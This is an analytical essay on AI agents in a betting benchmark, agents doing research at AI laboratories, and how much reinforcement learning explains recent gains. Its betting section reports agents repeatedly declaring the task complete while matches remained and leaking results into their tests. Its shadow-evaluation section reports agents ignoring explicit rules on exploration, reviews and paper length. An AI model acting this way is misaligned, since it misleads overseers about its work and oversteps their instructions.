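The first term is how far the bookmakers' forecasts are from the truth, and the second is how far the bettor's are. The money therefore grows only if the bettor's forecasts are closer to the truth than the bookmakers'. The table's last column estimates the second term minus the first. It is positive for every model, so by this estimate every model's forecasts were less accurate than the bookmakers'. The bookmakers' margin of about 5% also made winning harder.

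The human comparison involved one specialist who had built football models for two years and one AI researcher who knew nothing about betting, and each had a week. With only two people and one season, luck could easily account for their results. By the specialist's own probabilities, the same 39 bets would lose money 38% of the time. Grady and colleagues also conclude that the older Dixon–Coles method beat every model, but in their table it beat only three of the five.

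Most people would lose money in this market, so a loss doesn't prove that an agent is incompetent. But the rules allowed an easy way to avoid large losses. An agent that bet one penny on each matchday would have lost at most £1.20, or about 0.5%, which is better than any model's average or the AI researcher's result. Only one run came close to this approach. After about 160 tool calls of preparation, a GPT-5.4 agent found that its forecasts were slightly worse than the bookmakers' and bet a penny on 60% of the matchdays.

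The agents couldn't have learned this from their winnings alone. Someone who loses 5 pence per pound on average, with equal stakes at about even odds, needs roughly 1,600 bets before the loss is clearly more than bad luck. An agent had to compare its forecasts with the bookmakers' on past matches, and many agents ran such checks badly. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent let information about the results leak into its forecasts or its tests on past matches. One Opus agent's test showed a return of 9,858%.

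### Mistakes that agents noticed but did not fix

In many runs the agent described its problem correctly and then did nothing about it. A GLM-5 agent wrote three reports on its own losses. It correctly blamed a fixed 25% chance of a draw and an exaggerated home advantage, but never changed either. Another noticed that its forecasts for Luton Town were worthless because the newly promoted club had no Premier League matches in the data. It stopped betting on Luton but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had also just been promoted. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general way of dealing with promoted teams.

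Some agents also failed to act on their plans. In seven runs, the agent wrote code for Kelly's formula but never used it when betting. In one of these, Kimi K2.5 got stuck sending the same malformed command about 50 times, then bet 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton through a garbled call. Another Kimi agent used a working forecasting model to increase its £220 to £374, but abandoned the model in mid-December and finished with £25.

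Some agents lost track of where they were in the season. In eight runs, the agent declared the task complete while matches remained. One Kimi agent did so 39 times as its money fell from £220 to £40. A season can use up to 1.7 million tokens, so the harness has to compact the context. A summary that wrongly described the season as finished could explain these declarations, though Grady and colleagues did not test this.

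Agents that kept updating their methods lost 11.1% on average, those that partially updated them lost 49.6%, and those that never did lost 70.0%. Much of that difference may come from the models, because most of the adaptable runs were by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Gemini's runs are a better comparison because they all used the same model. The one Gemini agent that retrained its forecasts every day gained 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But the most profitable Opus run never adapted and did well with small stakes.

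The Opus agent that lost £28 on the opening match adapted usefully. It found that its program was mostly predicting how often home teams win, and replaced it with a simpler goal-scoring model that stayed close to the bookmakers' odds. Its money had fallen to £135, but it finished with £219.

To judge strategies separately from luck, Grady and colleagues had experts from betting funds write a 52-point rubric. The specialist's strategy scored 73.1%, while Opus 4.6's averaged 26.5% and GPT-5.4's 22.3%. Giving Opus more than 30 research papers, or running it in Claude Code, improved neither its strategy nor its returns. Giving it the rubric raised its score to 55.0% and its average return to −0.7% over three runs. This suggests that Opus could carry out much of a good plan but did not come up with one on its own. The improvement in returns is less certain, because returns from two runs of the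 same model could differ by more than 60 percentage points.

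## Agents doing research inside AI laboratories

In KellyBench, Opus 4.6 came up with a much better betting strategy once it had the experts' rubric. Researchers at AI laboratories give agents that kind of guidance every day, because they decide what to investigate and hand over parts of the work. OpenAI published records of how its agents did on such work in September and November 2026. Google DeepMind published a smaller set of records when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model.

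### How OpenAI counted successes

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It based this claim on its researchers' everyday use of coding agents, counting everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

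These tasks were not written as a test, so OpenAI needed another way to grade them. It sorted them by the estimated time a person would need to complete them, and an AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks whose real outcome the classifier could establish, and left out of its chart any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

These figures are less reliable than METR's, since METR times people on many of its tasks and scores the attempts with programs. Leaving out unclear outcomes could also change the success rate a lot. If a fifth of all tasks had unclear outcomes and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the rate for all tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

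OpenAI published an update on 18 November with figures for March to October. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates count only tasks that agents completed on their own, whereas OpenAI's September figures also counted successes in which a researcher had stepped in. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. The figures from the two posts therefore can't be combined into one series.

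An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a researcher time. Suppose a task would take her three hours, and a failed attempt is worthless. At a 46% success rate, handing it over spares her an average of 0.46 × 3 = 1.38 hours of work, so she saves time overall if writing the request and checking the result take less than about 83 minutes. Checking can take longer than that. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

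OpenAI's researchers evidently think the agents are worth their cost. At list prices, the median researcher's daily use cost more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth a day. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

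OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The choices were hypothetical and the staff don't pay for the agents themselves, so the answers are better evidence of how much they rely on agents than of how much faster research is going.

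OpenAI's other indicators have similar limits. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Researchers posted less in a main channel for asking other teams for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours. That suggests agents have taken over much of the troubleshooting, which is useful but only one part of research.

### Which tasks agents complete

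Success varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's summary with two that iXBT reported from the same update. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
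| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, all between August and October.

Monitoring a run mostly means watching measurements and reporting when something looks wrong, which can take a person hours without being difficult. Inference code can fail in more ways because it has to be fast as well as correct, often across many chips. Taylor and Taylor think developers are short of realistic long tasks to train agents on, so the 29% for environments matters for training itself.

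These differences also affect the headline figures. OpenAI warned that some of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers gave agents only monitoring and inference code, and monitoring went from one task in five to one in two, the combined success rate would rise from 36% to 52% even if agents had improved at neither. In September, OpenAI reported notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates.

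The change in the mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole 23-point rise on two-to-four-hour tasks, because for that, 43% of all tasks would have had to switch from inference code to monitoring. Researchers may also have given agents harder monitoring or coding tasks as the agents got better, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by running old and new models on the same sample of past requests.

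Researchers rarely handed over the decisions about what to study. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research activities, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the output. The success rates therefore show how well agents do the work that researchers delegate, but provide very little evidence about whether agents could choose what to work on.

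OpenAI asked its staff where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae reports that the pre-training researchers credited every central idea in GPT-6 Astra to people, with models helping only to implement them. They said they developed some of the ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had supplied key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the stage that includes reinforcement learning) and in safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

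The accounts rely on researchers' memories, and it's hard to say who had an idea that emerged in a conversation. Still, the change between two models released about two and a half months apart is the strongest sign in the report that agents are starting to contribute more than labour. One pre-training researcher thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention but had no confidence that this would last.

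### Naam's 9 and 16 minutes

On 21 November, Naam used the laboratories' figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue against forecasts based on benchmarks. He estimated that agents complete 80% of tasks that are about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Google's chart covered a single period, so it can't show a trend. Naam's OpenAI figure is higher than the one OpenAI reported because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

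By comparison, METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. Naam estimated horizons for newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. His estimates were roughly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure, and six hours, 41 times the Google figure. He also found that *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, overestimated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold.

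OpenAI's four published rates allow a rough check of the 16 minutes. Suppose that a share *u* of the tasks can't be done at all, and that success on the rest follows METR's curve:

$$p(t)=\frac{1-u}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

If the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, each month's rates determine *h* and β. The table gives the resulting horizons for the tasks that can be done.

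| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 16 min |
| 10% | 1 h | 3 h | 15 min | 26 min |
| 20% | 1 h 12 min | 4 h 8 min | 19 min | 44 min |

With no impossible tasks, the curve also gives 16 minutes for October. The match is partly luck, because Naam's figure already includes an allowance for impossible requests, so his estimate without it must have been lower, and because the curve extends far below two hours, where the four rates provide no data. The table is more useful for showing how much the allowance matters. If a fifth of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent can't succeed on more than 80% of them, and a small change in that share moves the 80% horizon a long way.

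Naam's main claim holds up well under this check. Even if a fifth of the tasks are impossible, an 80% horizon of 44 minutes is only about a twelfth of nine hours.

His claim that the gap is growing is more sensitive to the assumptions. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about 3.9-fold in seven months. In the table, the 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold if no tasks are impossible and 2.3-fold if a fifth are. The 50% horizon grew between 2.6-fold and 3.4-fold. Growth is slower than METR's trend in every case, but at the 50% level the difference is modest, and a changing mix of tasks could have produced it or hidden a larger one.

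Much of the remaining gap may come from how each side measures human time, since METR measures how long a task takes a newcomer. An employee who asks an agent why last night's training run slowed down may already know which log to open and which change to suspect. If that employee needs 15 minutes, a newcomer might need two hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume a person who knows the project, OpenAI would record the same task as much shorter than METR would.

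Naam accepts this point and mentions estimates that the difference could be as much as tenfold, but he argues that this leaves most of the discrepancy unexplained. However, the full tenfold difference would reduce his 33-fold gap to about threefold, and if a fifth of the tasks were also impossible, almost none of the gap would be left. Both assumptions are generous, so they don't show that the gap is an illusion, but its size could be a few times or more than thirty times, depending on quantities that nobody outside the laboratories can measure.

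Naam is right to use the employee's time for forecasts about automating AI research, though, because agents would take over work from people who know their projects well.

His choice of the 80% threshold is less convincing, because a researcher who can check the work may gain from an agent that succeeds half the time, as in the three-hour example. On the curve with no impossible tasks, OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of more than two hours in October and a success rate of roughly 17% on a 24-hour task, which is about three working days. That rate is consistent with OpenAI's claim that its research intern can do some tasks of a few days, but it suggests that a researcher couldn't rely on the intern to finish them.

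METR has been open about how its tasks differ from real work. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* forecasters warned of a possibly significant gap between benchmark horizons and real work, and that they have since updated their forecasts. Epoch AI had already raised the same puzzle when the best models had horizons of about an hour, noting that people were still writing emails even though most take less than an hour to write.

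Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes gaps quickly. Even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, which would take about two years at 3.6 months each. The main question is therefore whether agents' time horizons on real work grow at the same rate as those METR measures. Seven months of data from one company, where researchers were changing which tasks they gave to agents, aren't enough to settle that.

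Naam used almost no data from Anthropic. He complained that the company had released nothing as detailed and high-quality as OpenAI's records. He also complained that it had made METR redact the most compelling evidence from METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, which the next section covers. Without Anthropic's figures for success by task length, outsiders can't check whether its agents do better on its staff's work than OpenAI's do.

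### Questions from two unpublished papers

All of these records cover tasks that researchers chose and could break into pieces. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project, starting from a question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, calls the method a "shadow evaluation" because the agent works on the same question as a not-yet-published study by human researchers.

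In one experiment, AI agents worked on the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. Each agent received one question, thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power, and six days. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did the engineering and wrote up their results as papers. The researchers who had done the original work wrote the questions and reviewed the agents' papers. This avoids two problems with public benchmarks. The models could not have trained on the answers or found them online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same questions.

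The reviewers rejected both papers without hesitation. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results. The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong.

The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but they tested these on poor or synthetic data, got discouraging results and quickly dropped them. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day, and neither changed its approach in any basic way during the remaining five days. The agents took the poor results as evidence against their ideas, whereas a human researcher might have asked whether the data or the idea was at fault.

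The agents ended each run with more than half of their budget for model use unspent and hours left before the deadline, although they could see how much they had used and their instructions encouraged them to spend it. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to request a review from an AI tool and how long the paper could be.

The AI reviews found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. But the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings and continuing in the same direction, much as some KellyBench agents had kept methods they knew were faulty. Finding a mistake and acting on it seem to be partly separate skills. Written criticism also gives an agent less guidance than a score like EdgeBench's, and these agents had to work out for themselves what a better paper would look like.

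The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. That could have made them harsher, but it wouldn't explain the unspent budget or the ignored instructions. Two papers are also too few to estimate how often agents would fail at this kind of project. The newest models in OpenAI's November report came out after the test. Some of the faults, such as stopping early, look easier to fix than the agents' poor judgement about which results to trust.

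A researcher supervising either agent could have told it on the first day to find better data and keep going. OpenAI's staff routinely provide that kind of correction, so agents may speed up a laboratory's research considerably while still failing at whole projects on their own. Staff interviewed for OpenAI's November report similarly said that agents still lack "research taste" and sometimes produce poor work that needs close review before anyone runs it at a larger scale.

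## How much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning

Agents' help to researchers is one of several possible reasons why models have improved so fast. Since 2024 developers have also pre-trained larger models, let models use more computing power on each answer, written better harnesses, and put far more computing power into reinforcement learning. Because all of this happened at once, it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

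The cleanest evidence comes from testing the same model before and after reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero and Meituan with LongCat. But the developers of the strongest models rarely publish such comparisons, so outsiders have to rely on the timing of releases, estimates of computing power and, in one case, an inspection by METR.

### The jump at o1

OpenAI's first reasoning models produced the two largest increases in the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. o1-preview raised the record from 130.0 to 135.9 in September 2024, and o1 raised it from 136.6 to 142.7 in December. The record rose 12.7 points in those three months, which is about ten months of progress at the pace Epoch AI estimates for the period since 2024, about 15 points a year. Large-scale reinforcement learning was the most obvious difference between these models and earlier ones.

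GPT-5 is a second piece of evidence. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier model that did not reason at length before answering. GPT-5 still set a record on the index, so its gain can't have come from a bigger training run. The gain didn't necessarily come from reinforcement learning, because better data or more efficient pre-training would also produce a better model with less computing power.

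Developers have also disclosed a little about how much reinforcement learning they do. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) cite OpenAI as reporting that it used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and xAI as reporting a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. They also calculate that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much computing power as the pre-training of its base model.

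Because reinforcement learning starts from such a small share of compute, a developer can increase it tenfold only once or twice before the total rises substantially. The table starts from R1-Zero's share and sets pre-training compute to 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total with pre-training | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 1.04 | – |
| 0.375 | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 3.75 | 4.75 | 3.5 times |
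| 37.5 | 38.5 | 8.1 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the total training cost by a third, and the third tenfold increase multiplies it by eight. If much of the progress since 2024 came from the cheap early increases, progress should slow once they run out. *METR Time Horizons* used this argument to predict a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

### An earlier start and longer answers

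Epoch dates the start of the faster trend to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. If that date is right, something other than o1's training started the acceleration.

The April date may be too early, though. It marks where a slower trend line meets a faster one, and a sudden jump in scores makes them meet earlier. According to Epoch, the record rose about half as fast before the change, so the two lines move apart by roughly 7 points a year. If the faster line was only 3 points above the slower one in September 2024, the lines would cross in April. o1-preview alone was a jump of 5.9 points, so the acceleration could have begun with o1.

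A more serious complication is that a reasoning model uses much more computing power on each answer. When o1 beat GPT-4o, it had both more training and more time to work. The Olmo experiment showed that some of the benefit of longer reasoning is available without reinforcement learning. On the harder AIME problems, forcing the opening of the Qwen3-4B base model's answers improved its results about a third as much as reinforcement learning did. This result covers one small model on one test, but few studies have measured both effects.

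The harness also affects scores. Summaries and restarts alone added more than 16 points to LongCat's score on BrowseComp, nearly as many as reinforcement learning added on VitaBench. Epoch's index can't separate these effects, because a developer's best score on a benchmark usually combines its newest model with its newest harness and a high token limit.

### The shape of the returns

Khatri and colleagues tried to make the returns predictable. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to solve mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems, and every 100 training steps they had the model attempt each of these 16 times. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

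$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here *C* is the computing power used so far, *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*mid is the computing power that produces half of the possible gain, and *B* sets the steepness. EdgeBench's curve for an agent's score over 12 hours has the same form.

With the team's best recipe, ScaleRL, *B* was about 2. A model that has made half of its possible gain would then reach 80% of it after one doubling of computing power, 94% after two, and 98.5% after three. Any further training of the same kind could add at most the remaining 1.5%.

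The team checked the formula by fitting it to the first part of a run and predicting the rest. In the longest test, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. A developer can therefore find out with relatively little compute whether a recipe is worth scaling up. The ceiling varied by about 0.02 between three identical runs.

Most changes to the recipe affected how fast the model approached the ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with more decimal places raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because small rounding differences between the machines that generate answers and those that update the model had been distorting training. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling.

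Model size mattered most in judging how much of the gain to credit to reinforcement learning. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning. The contributions of pre-training and reinforcement learning therefore aren't separate, since a better pre-trained model gains more from the same reinforcement learning.

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a small model's score from 30% to 50% and a large model's from 40% to 75%. The total gain, from the small model without reinforcement learning to the large model with it, is 45 points. If the developer trains the small model first and then enlarges it, reinforcement learning accounts for 20 points, or 44% of the gain. If the developer enlarges the model first, reinforcement learning accounts for 35 points, or 78%. Both answers are correct, so any single percentage for reinforcement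 learning's share depends on an unstated choice of order.

Khatri and colleagues tested only tasks with a single answer, in mathematics and some programming. They left training over many turns, the kind used for agents, to future work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Either could forecast results in mathematics up to about twice the computing power already used, which is far short of the tenfold increases that developers have made between models. Forecasts were less reliable in coding and planning.

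The same paper gives a reason why pre-training limits the gains. Its researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and sorted its answers to 240 questions by strategy. Training reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the base model had not tried in 16 attempts at the same question. These strategies may not be new, because one that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time.

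In mathematics, the trained model usually solved fewer problems than the base model when both had 1,024 attempts per problem, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task where almost all of the base model's attempts failed, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. By this measure, reinforcement learning seems to add most where the base model can find a working approach but rarely does.

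### Ord's estimate of the price

In 2025 Toby Ord, whose half-life formula appears in the section on METR, used the two charts that OpenAI published with o1 to estimate how much computing power these gains require. By his reading, raising a model's AIME score from about 20% to 80% takes about 100 times as much computing power for answering, or about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in computing power therefore adds about 30 points when used for answering and about 15 when used for reinforcement learning.

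Ord concluded that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models make good use of a longer chain of thought. On this view, developers had already made the cheap increases by late 2025, and further progress would depend more on longer answers, which add to the cost of every use.

Ord's figure looks far worse than Khatri and colleagues' curve, on which a model with *B* near 2 needs only four times the computing power to go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. But their curve describes the gains from one recipe on one model, with a ceiling at a pass rate of about 61%. Ord's figure covers absolute accuracy on a test, over a much wider range of computing power. A developer who has reached one recipe's ceiling has to change something else to improve further, and the curve doesn't include the resources needed for that change.

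The main weakness of Ord's estimate is that it treats the computing power needed for a given gain as fixed. The figure comes from an early reasoning model, and the precision fix shows that a better recipe can raise results without extra computing power. A better pre-trained model also reduces the computing power needed, as with Llama 4 Scout. Lambert wrote on Interconnects in 2025 that he expected developers to start fewer pre-training runs and lengthen the reinforcement learning after each one, which would make both effects harder for outsiders to see.

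The 2026 figures don't show the slowdown predicted by the argument that early increases were cheap. METR's latest doubling time for time horizons is 3.6 months, and Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend on Epoch's index. But neither figure measures how much developers spent, and developers could have kept up the pace for a while by spending more.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on AI's own contribution. Over 11 weeks, a small METR team examined Anthropic's data on training, computing power and staffing, reviewed benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

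The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI.

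According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI's share of total progress is smaller. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, which is 0.72, or 38% of the new pace. Anthropic would have made the rest of the progress anyway. The estimate of the acceleration also varies with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. The table applies the 80% share to each estimate.

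| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Share of current progress due to AI's help |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 7% |
| 1.4 times | 23% |
| 1.9 times | 38% |
| 2.9 times | 52% |

Unreleased models also raise the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that it was about 1.7 before the most recent internal models and 1.9 after. He thinks that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

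According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR gave two reasons its figure could be too high. The faster pace might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. The first is plausible because agents do much worse at Epoch's own work and on METR's tests of judgement than on checkable tasks.

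The largest problem is that outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

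Estimates based on staff opinion and on the amount of code are much higher than 1.9. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. Earlier, in July, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If research output grew with the cube root of the amount of code, for instance, eight times the code would double it. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful when agents write most of it, and he noted that others at METR disagreed.

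Researchers can produce much more while models improve only somewhat faster, because experiments also need computing power, which agents can't add. Some of the effect is also delayed. The best internal model finished training in September or October, so any help it has given its users will mostly show up in models that Anthropic hasn't trained yet.

### Did reinforcement learning arrive late at Anthropic?

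The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents had much to do with Anthropic's acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates Epoch's index by company and finds that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose trend became about twice as steep. Anthropic's trend did not change that year, but it steepened by about the same factor in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were too weak to help much in 2024. So Anthropic's may be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning arriving there a year later.

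OpenAI's experience since then supports this. Its researchers now use thousands of dollars' worth of agents a day, but nostalgebraist sees only one change of pace in its scores. If agents had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, we would expect at least some similar effect at OpenAI.

Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation requires that it did not scale up this training until months later. METR's finding about training compute also counts against the explanation, although a company could move computing power from pre-training to reinforcement learning without the total growing any faster. METR saw figures for computing power in each area and may have ruled this out, but the redactions make it impossible to tell. Lorica reports that METR thinks factors other than AI's help probably played a larger role in late 2025. If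 so, reinforcement learning or something else started the change and AI's help became the main cause later, so METR and nostalgebraist may disagree mainly about 2026.

Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, doubts that AI sped up researchers at any laboratory before models such as GPT-5-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at least 18 months after Epoch's index began to rise faster. He suspects that laboratories are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points and that the acceleration will be temporary. If the early increases in reinforcement learning were responsible, progress should slow as further increases become expensive, whereas if AI's help is responsible, each better model should help to keep up the pace. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

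### What spending explains

According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they left open how much of the gain came from AI.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Anthropic, whose models' progress sped up most recently, also had the fastest revenue growth, at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. Todd also suggests that Claude Mythos may owe its results to an unusually large increase in training compute.

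This doesn't contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. A company could also improve its next model by spending more on staff, small experiments, and the environments and expert rubrics that reinforcement learning needs, none of which are training runs.

The two accounts may also overlap. When a researcher uses $2,400 worth of agents in a day, an economist could record that as higher spending, and METR could record the result as AI's help. Both would be right, and the overlap grows as laboratories use their own models for more of their research. Much of the agents' skill also comes from reinforcement learning, so some of what METR credits to AI's help comes indirectly from that training.
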